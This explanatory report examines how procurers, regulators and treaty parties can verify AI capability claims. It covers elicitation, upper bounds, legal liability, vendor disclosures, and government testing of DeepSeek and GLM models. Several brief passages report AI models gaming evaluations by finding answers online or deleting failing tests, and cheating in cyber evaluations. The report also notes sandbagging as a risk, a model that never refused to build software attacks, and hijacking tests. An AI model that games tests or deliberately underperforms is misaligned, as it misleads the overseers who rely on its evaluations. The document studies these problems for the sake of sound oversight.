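# Verifying AI capability claims for treaties and procurement

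## What a capability claim says, and who relies on it

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can or cannot do under stated conditions. Companies make such claims when they sell AI systems, regulators use them to decide which safety duties apply, and states might one day exchange them under a treaty. The buyer, regulator or state that acts on a claim is the relying party, and it nearly always knows less about the system than the party making the claim. Verification is the attempt to close that gap. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines verification as one party's ability to attest to what another has done. Its examples range from the size of a training run to the results of a safety test.

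In the first of two invented cases, a benefits agency wants software that sorts incoming applications into those that need a caseworker and those that don't, and a vendor offers an AI system with "90% accuracy". The agency handles 10,000 applications a month, so at face value the system would make 1,000 mistakes a month. The accuracy figure would be the same whether those mistakes sent letters to the wrong desk or led to families being refused money, which would be far more serious. The vendor may also have measured accuracy on tidy typed forms, using a version of the model that it has since replaced.

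In the other case, a state tells a rival that none of its models exceeds an agreed limit on a capability such as breaking into computer networks. No treaty sets such a limit today. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that the AI dialogue the United States and China announced in September 2026 has no enforcement or verification mechanisms. The state's declaration could be a lie, or it could be sincere but wrong because its testers missed something a model can do. It could also be true of every declared model while an undeclared laboratory trains another.

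### The parts of a claim

A claim that someone else can check has roughly this form: version V of a model, run in harness H at a cost of no more than C per task, succeeds on a share p of tasks of type T. A claim of "90% accuracy" gives p but omits the model version, harness, cost limit and task type.

The version matters because one product name can cover a large and a small model, each with a reasoning mode that the user can switch on or off. Researchers often omit these details. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off, and only 18.4% of all full-text papers gave the date of the test. The audit's corrected estimate is that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a category. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability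 claim without its settings is a claim about only one testing configuration. The audit covered only academic papers, and vendors may report these details better or worse, but policy papers cite the abstracts it audited.

The tasks in a test stand in for the work the relying party cares about. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score is an inference about capability and presupposes a theory of what being capable at the task means. The US standards agency NIST, in a statistical report written partly for procurers (AI 800-3), separates accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from "generalized accuracy", the expected accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. Neither measures accuracy on the procuring agency's own forms, which have coffee stains and missing pages.

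The harness, which many researchers call a scaffold, is the software around the model in a test, including its tools, memory, prompts and retries. It can matter more than the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe an old example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. In a new harness built by another team, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

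That last step, from 71% to 100%, comes from the counting rule alone. Suppose a model solves a task in one try out of three. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%. Evaluators call this score pass@k, where k is the number of tries. The benefits agency should use the 33% figure because it decides each application once, while the rival state should use the 98% figure because a hacker can try ten times and needs only one success.

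Cost matters for a similar reason. More reasoning effort generally raises the score, so if a vendor reports the score from an expensive setting but delivers a cheaper one, the score is accurate but doesn't describe the delivered product.

### How a model is evaluated

An evaluation is a test in which an evaluator gives a model tasks and scores the results. The most practical current description of evaluation is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It covers only the simplest evaluations, those a computer can grade, and leaves out tests of AI agents, assessments by human experts and studies of how much a model helps a human user.

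The evaluator first writes down what it wants to measure and why, then picks tasks that plausibly measure it. It fixes the prompts and settings and runs each task several times, because answers vary from run to run. It has the output marked by a program or by another language model that has been checked against human graders, and reports the score with a margin of error. Somebody then has to read the transcripts, because models sometimes pass without solving the task, for example by finding the answers online or deleting a test that their code fails.

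Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. The evaluator rewords instructions, adjusts reasoning effort, and sees what helps. This risks overfitting the prompt to the quirks of those particular questions, so the guidance recommends dividing the tasks. Out of a hundred, an evaluator might study a handful by hand, tune on seventy-odd, and keep the rest unseen until the final run, which produces the published score. The guidance lists tuning on the tasks used for the reported score among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

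Small shortfalls in elicitation compound. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine test settings that each deliver 90% of what the best choice would. If the settings acted independently (they admit this is a simplification), the tester would see 39% of the model's capability.

Testers want to measure a model's capability, which is harder to observe than its score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). A pass is decent evidence of competence, but a fail is ambiguous because the model may lack the capability, the prompt may have confused it, its safeguards may have made it refuse, or it may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

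How thoroughly an outsider can test a model depends on who holds its trained parameters, or weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, train it further, remove its safeguards and repeat a published test on the same file. With a closed model, unless the developer grants more access, an outsider can only send prompts to the developer's servers and read the responses, and the developer decides which version answers and with which safeguards. Open weights therefore make claims easier to check, but they also make a claimed limit less likely to stay true, because anyone who downloads the model can keep improving it after the test. Barnett and Thiergart add that attackers who hold the weights have essentially the same access as evaluators, who then lose any advantage that private access gave them.

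### Lower bounds, upper bounds and complete lists

The vendor makes a lower-bound claim, that the system can do at least this much. The rival state makes both an upper-bound claim, that each of these models can do no more than this, and a completeness claim, that there are no other models. The vendor's and the rival state's claims need very different evidence.

A lower bound means that at least one way of running the model succeeds, so one honest demonstration proves it. The agency wants somewhat more than this, because it needs the model to succeed at a steady rate on the agency's own applications. Barnett and Thiergart caution that a score on a standardised test set predicts performance on more tasks from that set, whereas real work comes from elsewhere. The agency can still run a trial on last year's applications and count how often the model succeeds.

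An upper bound on a model's capability means that no prompt, harness or further training within anyone's reach will push the model past the limit. Failed attempts cannot prove this, since the next attempt might succeed. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds under current methods, because no principled test exists for whether elicitation was good enough. For human misuse, they accept a weaker standard, at least in principle, under which the evaluators need only be better than the attackers at finding what the model can do.

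Developers make upper-bound arguments anyway, because their safety policies require them. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how they do this. A developer may show that a new model scores below an older one it had judged safe, or that the model lacks a skill without which an attack would stall. The most expensive method is to have novices work through a simulated attack and compare the success rates of those with and without the model. Each argument depends on its premise being true, for example that the older model was safe or that an attack would stall without the missing skill.

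A completeness claim covers a whole set of systems. Testing the declared systems, however thoroughly, gives no information about undeclared ones, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one scheme in which developers notify a government or an international body before they train a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power check for that notice before granting access. Such schemes typically use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, as a proxy for capability, because outsiders can count chips more easily than they can measure what a model can do.

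### Who gains from which error

A seller gains by overstating what its system can do, and it can do so without publishing a false number. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) presents a formal model in which firms have an incentive to steer benchmark design towards what they are good at when scores affect market access, regulation or reputation. The incentive grows with the stakes and with how easily private parties can influence the design. Firms can steer it through choices such as which skills to test, which failures to exclude, and when to retire a question that makes them look bad.

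A party to a treaty that caps capability gains by understating, since every point of capability that it hides is one that it may keep. (The pull isn't perfectly uniform. A state that wants to deter a rival might prefer to look stronger than it is.)

A developer with safety duties has reasons both to understate and to overstate a model's capabilities. Under the industry's own frameworks, a model that reaches a specified dangerous capability needs safeguards before release. Typically, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the developer makes the model decline certain requests from the general public. Such safeguards cost money and annoy customers, which gives the developer a reason to find the capability absent. But it also wants customers and investors to think its model is the best available. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which proposes simulating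 such situations, lists a provider's options under transparency mandates as over-promising, under-promising or credibly committing. The model itself could also distort the results. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) includes among its risks a model that underperforms to avoid the restrictions that high scores trigger.

A stricter-sounding metric doesn't always help the relying party. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds that a rule about accuracy for the worst-served group can be gamed through randomisation. To illustrate with invented numbers, one system is 100% accurate for group A and 60% for group B, a second is the reverse, and the rule requires at least 75% for every group. Neither system meets the rule on its own, but a provider that serves each one half the time, at random, would measure 80% accuracy for both groups and pass.

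A relying party should ask whether the claimant would benefit from overstating or understating the capability. A vendor that volunteers a weakness, or a state that reports a model over the limit, is speaking against its interest and deserves more credence than one whose claim suits it.

### From a claim to sound reliance

Between the words of a claim and a decision that rests on them, seven things have to hold:

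1. The claim is precise. It names the version, tasks, harness, success rate and cost.
2. The test is valid, meaning that it measures the ability in question and that the result carries over to the conditions the relying party cares about.
3. The evaluator fully elicited the model, or at least as far as the claim requires.
4. The tested model is the one in use. Two providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, according to the International Network's guidance.
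5. The evaluator is able and independent. Government status doesn't guarantee this: ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (CAISSI since its renaming that autumn), had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.
6. Nothing relevant is undeclared, whether an unfavourable test result or an entire model.
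7. The result is still current. It can expire even if nobody touches the model, because someone builds a better harness.

The benefits agency can accept a weak third link, since a model that does well under clumsy prompting will probably do no worse under good prompting. It should worry most about the second and fourth links. The rival state needs all seven and has the least access to check them.

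There are four main views on how far a relying party can secure these links. One is that it should trust accountable self-reports, because developers know their systems best and the law can punish them for false statements. Another is that it should trust independent tests, because developers should not assess themselves when money or security depends on the result. A third is that it should trust physical and technical evidence, such as chip counts, power use and signed records from the hardware, because this depends less on anyone's honesty. The last is that rivals cannot verify each other's AI capabilities well enough, so they should make only agreements that would survive cheating.

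## The case for relying on developers' own reports

The argument that a relying party should trust accountable self-reports starts with what developers know. A developer has the model's weights and training records, so it can run the model without the safeguards that outsiders face, compare it with unreleased versions, and train it further to see what happens. Its staff have usually spent months learning which prompts and tools get the best results from the model, so they are better placed than anyone else to bring out its full capabilities. Leading developers already publish much of what they find in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and risks.

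Outside testing also costs money and takes time, and an agency that insisted on it for every claim would buy very little. An office that orders printers relies on the maker's figure for pages per minute because it can return the printers or sue. Supporters of self-reporting want a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers report their own results and the law punishes false reports. The US government leans more towards self-reporting than punishment. It has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. How well the law deters false reports depends on how large the punishment is and how often it is imposed.

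### What a false claim costs

Suppose the benefits agency pays $2 million for the system with "90% accuracy". In use the system turns out to be right 70% of the time, which makes it worth only $1.2 million to the agency. (These numbers are invented, and the legal rules below are American.)

If the contract contains the 90% figure, the figure is a warranty, a promise about the product that the seller has to make good. The agency can recover the difference between what the vendor promised and what it delivered, here $800,000, without proving that the vendor knew the figure was wrong. The vendor therefore owes as much for honest overconfidence as for fraud, which gives it a reason to test before it promises. But vendors' standard terms often disclaim warranties, cap damages, and exclude anything a salesperson said beforehand, so the agency has to get the figure into the contract itself.

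A false-claims suit costs the vendor more. The federal False Claims Act applies to companies that knowingly bill the federal government on false pretences, and many states have similar laws covering state funds. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a vendor that never ran a test can't easily plead ignorance. The vendor owes three times the government's loss, or $2.4 million in the example, plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person can bring the suit on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. This matters for AI because most people who know that a test was rigged work for the company that rigged it.

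The rule against unsubstantiated advertising requires an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the regulator doesn't have to prove the claim false. If a company advertises 90% accuracy without an adequate test behind the number, it has broken the rule even if the number later turns out to be right. This suits AI claims, whose truth can depend on the harness and the choice of tasks, because the regulator can ask for the test records instead of having to disprove the claim.

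Securities law protects investors in a similar way. Shareholders can sue a company over a misstatement that a reasonable investor would have cared about. If the misstatement is in the documents for a public share offering, the company is liable even if it didn't mean to mislead. These rules are becoming relevant to the largest developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was planning to go public in November 2026, according to KSL.

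The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied the advertising rule to an AI accuracy claim in 2025. Workado sold an "AI Content Detector" that was meant to tell whether a text was written by a person or by a program such as ChatGPT. The company claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text from generative AI programs, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). The FTC's complaint cited independent testing that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. If half the texts in such a test came from humans, random guessing would score about 50%. Workado told customers that it had developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to work only on academic writing, which would explain the low accuracy on other text.

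Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. Under the order, which the FTC has since made final, the company may not advertise its detector's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence. According to Dori's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025), it must also keep its evidence and testing records, tell its subscribers about the settlement, and file compliance reports for three years. Dori lists no fine, although a company that later breaks a final order can face one. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects "competent and reliable evidence" for AI to require information about how the company trained and tested the model, but describes the standards as still developing. Other vendors could reasonably see the risk of paperwork and embarrassment as only a weak deterrent to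 publishing an unsupported accuracy figure.

A penalty also deters only if the vendor expects to pay it. If the false 90% claim earns the vendor $500,000 in profit and exposes it to $2.4 million in liability, lying is profitable unless the chance of being made to pay is above about 21% (500,000 divided by 2.4 million). In the Workado case, somebody had to test the detector before anyone could say the claim was false, so the legal deterrent depended on the independent testing it is supposed to make less necessary. Customers do much of this testing for free with ordinary products, because they notice when the software gets things wrong. But they can't check a developer's report that its model has not crossed a danger threshold in this way, so such a report could be false for years before anyone found out.

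### How far a claim should move the buyer

The value of a claim as evidence depends on how often vendors would make it if it were false. Imagine 200 vendors, of which 100 have a system that can do the agency's job and 100 don't, so that before hearing anything the agency should put the chance that a given vendor is capable at 50%. Of the capable vendors, 95 say that their system can do the job. In a market where exaggeration is free, 80 of the incapable ones say so too. The agency then hears 175 claims, of which 95 are true:

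P(capable | claim) = 95 / (95 + 80) ≈ 54%

The claim has moved the agency by four percentage points. Now suppose that liability frightens most of the incapable vendors, so that only 20 of them still make the claim:

P(capable | claim) = 95 / (95 + 20) ≈ 83%

The capable vendors make the same claims in both markets, but their claims are more credible in the second because the other vendors have more to lose by lying. A vendor's silence is also stronger evidence that it lacks the capability. In the first market, 5 of the 25 vendors that make no claim are capable, or 20%. In the second, 85 make no claim and the same 5 are capable, or about 6%.

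The result depends on the assumptions. If only one vendor in ten can deliver what the agency wants, the same liability raises the agency's belief in a vendor's claim to only about 35%, so the claim is still more likely to be false than true. Liability can also deter honest vendors, who may worry about being sued if a customer later interprets a test differently. If only 50 of the 100 capable vendors make the claim, alongside the 20 incapable ones, the agency's belief reaches 71% rather than 83%.

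Vendors can also avoid liability by making vague claims. Courts generally treat "highly accurate" or "revolutionary" as sales talk that no sensible buyer takes literally, so an incapable vendor can use such words at little risk. A vague claim is therefore still worth about 54%, however strict the law is about numbers. Liability makes a claim more credible only if somebody could prove the claim wrong, which is one more reason for a buyer to demand the version, tasks, harness, success rate and cost.

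### California's rule on false statements about danger

Warranties and advertising rules mostly concern claims that a product is good. California also penalises false statements about whether the most advanced models are dangerous. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model that takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. By the time they release each new model, they must publish a transparency report covering basics such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them.

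Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Their transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's emergency services office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

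SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. SB 53 therefore doesn't help the benefits agency, because a vendor's accuracy figure isn't about catastrophic risk.

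The California Legislature barred developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not misstate whether they follow their own frameworks. A violation costs up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, although several false statements could bring several penalties.

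SB 53's good-faith exemption matters more than the size of the fine. It excuses honest mistakes if they were reasonable, whereas a warranty makes the seller pay for them. Suppose a developer tests a model for hacking ability with a clumsy harness, sincerely concludes that it is harmless, and publishes that conclusion. If other competent developers would have tested it the same way, the developer has probably broken no rule, even though the statement is wrong. This is a sensible way to treat people who are trying to be honest, but a party relying on the report for an upper bound on the model's ability is exposed to sincere errors as well as lies.

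SB 53 makes lies easier to uncover. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report serious dangers or violations to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy permits. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator would have something to compare with the public version.

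### What vendors write when governments ask

The argument for self-reports assumes that the relying party receives a claim specific enough to check. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined the information US local governments get from AI vendors. The GovAI Coalition, an alliance of more than 600 public-sector organisations, asks vendors to fill in the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions on matters such as training data, performance and governance. The researchers analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

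Of the 39 sheets, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 named a metric without a number. One vendor that gave a figure wrote "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is close to the invented claim put to the benefits agency. None of the vendors reported results on a publicly available dataset, so an agency couldn't rerun their tests. Some answered a question about performance with a marketing figure, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time to write a report. Vendors were much better at explaining what their tools were for. On a transparency rubric, 16 of the 39 sheets got top marks for describing uses and limits, while 22 got the lowest mark for training data.

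The interviews partly explain this. The Coalition keeps a public registry of completed sheets, and vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they saw the form as a chance to attract customers. They also worried that public-records laws would expose their methods to competitors. "That's our edge," one said. Other vendors couldn't answer fully because they build their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and don't know what went into it. The case for self-reports rests on the claimant knowing the system best, but a company selling to a county housing office may know little about the model, even if it knows the office's paperwork very well.

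Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheets work as the start of a dialogue but not as standalone assessments. An agency can use even a thin answer to decide what to ask next. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", so an agency could ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. The researchers advise the Coalition, which mainly checks whether the sheets are complete, not to certify quality from the sheets alone. They think governments will probably also need audits, pilots or tests of the system.

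A defender of accountable self-reports could reply that the FactSheets were hardly accountable. The form is voluntary, and a vendor that leaves a box nearly empty has made no claim that anyone could sue over. On this reading, the FactSheets resemble the market in which a claim is worth 54%, and the study doesn't show what vendors would write under real liability. Kuehnert and colleagues hypothesize that mandatory disclosure would run into many of the same problems. Their sample is small and comes from a single form.

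The reply doesn't fully defend the view, because liability penalizes false statements and a vendor can avoid making them by disclosing less. The interviewed vendors already had reasons to withhold figures that were unrelated to product quality, so an agency can't treat a missing figure as an admission that the product is bad. It can, however, make the figure a condition of the sale. Whether the vendor then warrants the figure or withdraws it once lawyers are involved, the agency gains some evidence of how confident the vendor is in it.

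### What developers report about their own research

Developers are nearly the only source of information on how far AI has automated AI research. Governments want to know this because faster research would produce other capabilities sooner and make any statement about a model's limits go out of date more quickly.

In September 2026 Anthropic published its own measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely by itself. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Using internal records, including Slack messages, the company put the AL4 share of its AI research and development at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's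 *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

Anthropic used its own models as the raters. If those models overestimate how much of a task the AI did, or if a new version overestimates it more than the last, the index will rise with no change in the work. Outsiders can't detect this without the Slack messages. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

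Other figures describe roughly the same development. In June, the company said that Claude writes 80% of its code (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). The system card for Haiku 5.5 reported that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, employees using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The figure is therefore 26%, 80%, 1.7 times or 12 times, depending on whether one measures tasks, code, the pace of improvement or how productive people feel. All four could be accurate, but the developer defines each measure and decides when to publish it, and no outside body produces a regular series to compare them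 with.

One outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The system card's estimate of 1.7 is well inside that range. According to Infobae, the two estimates differ mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. This is good evidence for relying on self-reports, since outsiders with access to the records got nearly the same answer as the developer. But METR used Anthropic's own benchmark index, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress, so the two estimates could share an error. METR treated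 the employee polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR was less satisfied with Anthropic's written reports on risk. It compared the public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by KSL. One would expect understatement from a developer whose safety duties grow with its models' abilities, but data that lagged behind a fast-changing situation could also produce it. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The section relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little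 evidence about overall risk because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

Readers can't check METR's work, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. Both reasons may well be sincere, but they also apply to almost anything important that a leading developer could report about itself. Still, the public knows about the understatement in August because Anthropic opened its records to people who were free to criticise it, which SB 53 did not require.

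## The case for testing by governments and independent evaluators

METR could catch the understatement in August only because Anthropic let it see the records. A relying party that runs the test itself doesn't need the developer's account of the results, so the developer's honesty and care matter much less. The tester chooses the tasks, sees every failure, and can test rival products under the same conditions. It also gets the transcripts, so it can check whether the model cheated, which a buyer who receives only a score can't do. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and CAISI, the US testing centre, uses AI tools to search transcripts for it, according to NIST.

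Suppose the benefits agency again faces 200 vendors, half of them capable, and gives every system a trial that 95% of the capable ones pass and 10% of the incapable ones pass by luck. A pass then means:

P(capable | pass) = 95 / (95 + 10) ≈ 90%

This is higher than the 83% confidence that a claim justified when liability deterred most of the vendors willing to exaggerate. The agency can also lengthen the trial to reduce the 10%, whereas it can do little about how many vendors are willing to exaggerate. But no agency can afford 200 trials, so it makes more sense for one public laboratory to test a model once and share the results. CAISI has an agreement to support evaluation at the procurement stage with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government (NIST).

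### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and published the results in May. It ran the model on cloud servers with Nvidia H200 and B200 chips. According to CAISI's report on a later model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre's staff downloaded DeepSeek's weights from the sharing site Hugging Face instead of using the developer's own service. DeepSeek therefore could not watch the test or send answers from a better model.

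CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, with reasoning turned up to the maximum. A fresh installation can still have faults that a tester mistakes for weaknesses in the model. To rule this out, CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported. This check is sensible but limited, because GPQA questions are multiple-choice and a matching score can't show that the model was also working properly in long sessions with tools.

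For those longer tasks, every model ran in the same simple harness from Inspect, an open-source testing tool. Each task had a cap on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The cap was a million tokens for the hacking tasks and half a million for one of the programming benchmarks, and tokens the model read counted for less than tokens it wrote.

CAISI used nine benchmarks, seven of them public, in five domains. It built one of the other two, PortBench, and keeps it private. In PortBench, a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language and CAISI runs hidden checks on the result. The other, ARC-AGI-2, is a set of abstract puzzles that its owner calls "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the questions. Evaluators hold questions back because public ones can end up in a model's training data, so that the model recalls answers instead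 of working them out. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a 600-question chemistry benchmark with CAISI, gave this reason in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, saying that models overfit to widely distributed tests.

CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. These are its scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and two American models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

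| Benchmark | Task | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software | Held back | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Held back | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% |
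| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Combined score | | | 800 | 999 | 1,260 |

(DeepSeek's 32% on the hacking puzzles is an estimate from a subset of the tasks.)

### Two months behind or eight

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI ran its own test suite and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

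DeepSeek could get the more flattering answer without publishing a false number, because the answer depends on which benchmarks are included. Even on CAISI's figures, its model beats Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and comes within a point on another. Most of the gap to the frontier comes from the benchmarks in the first three rows of the table, none of which DeepSeek's technical report featured. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek's model by an average of 35 percentage points on those three and 4 on the other six.

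CAISI's results can't show whether DeepSeek's model had seen the public questions in training or is worse at the kind of work the three benchmarks involve. Unlike the rest, those three mostly involve long sessions with tools or unfamiliar puzzles. The hacking benchmark is also public, yet the model scored lowest on it, which is some evidence against the first explanation. A buyer who wants an AI agent has reason to worry under either.

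An earlier test showed the same pattern. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 93.1% on one mathematics benchmark, slightly ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

### How nine scores become one number

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students and also to work out how hard each question was. It treats models as the students. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability of success depends only on the difference:

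P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

In the formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ), so the logarithm of the odds is ability minus difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the gap between their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. A statistical fit finds the abilities and difficulties that best match the results of all the models on all the tasks.

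CAISI reports abilities on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro is at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, a gap of 460 points:

3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

So GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds are 1, GPT-5.5's are 12.5, and GPT-5.5 succeeds 12.5/13.5 of the time, or about 93%. The same gap makes a bigger or smaller difference elsewhere on the scale. A task that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time is one that GPT-5.5 should solve about 58% of the time, while 90% becomes 99%. (In later reports CAISI describes the scale as tenfold odds per 400 points, which puts the ratio at 14 and leaves the 93% unchanged.)

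Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap is between 420 and 500 points, and the ratio is between about 10 and 16.

Except on OTIS-AIME-2025, where GPT-5.5 got everything right and its odds are therefore infinite, no row of the table shows an odds ratio anywhere near 12.5. On PortBench, for example, going from 44% to 78% multiplies the odds by only 4.5. Part of the reason is that a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. If DeepSeek solves three tasks 5%, 50% and 95% of the time, then GPT-5.5, with 12.5 times the odds on each, solves them 40%, 93% and nearly 100% of the time. The average rises from 50% to 77%, which multiplies the odds by only 3.4. The 12.5 figure therefore applies to single tasks, and using it for a whole benchmark overestimates the stronger model's score.

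The method also assumes that one general ability explains results in every domain. This assumption fits the mathematics rows poorly, since DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 tie on PUMaC at 96%, each missing about two of 55 problems. Someone buying a mathematics tutor should use those rows rather than the 800 figure.

### Z.ai's claims beside CAISI's results

In June 2026 another Chinese company, Z.ai, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and CAISI's July report on it quotes the company's claims alongside CAISI's own results. Z.ai called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, which CAISI thought was probably right. CAISI disagreed with Z.ai's claim that the model's capability was "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8". GLM-5.2 scored about 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, and was 12 points behind on the public SWE-Bench Verified.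 Overall, CAISI rated it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Z.ai reported nothing about GLM-5.2's hacking ability, its safeguards, or its resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. CAISI tested all three. It found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 and never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. A law against false statements wouldn't have produced any of these findings, because Z.ai had made no statement about these subjects.

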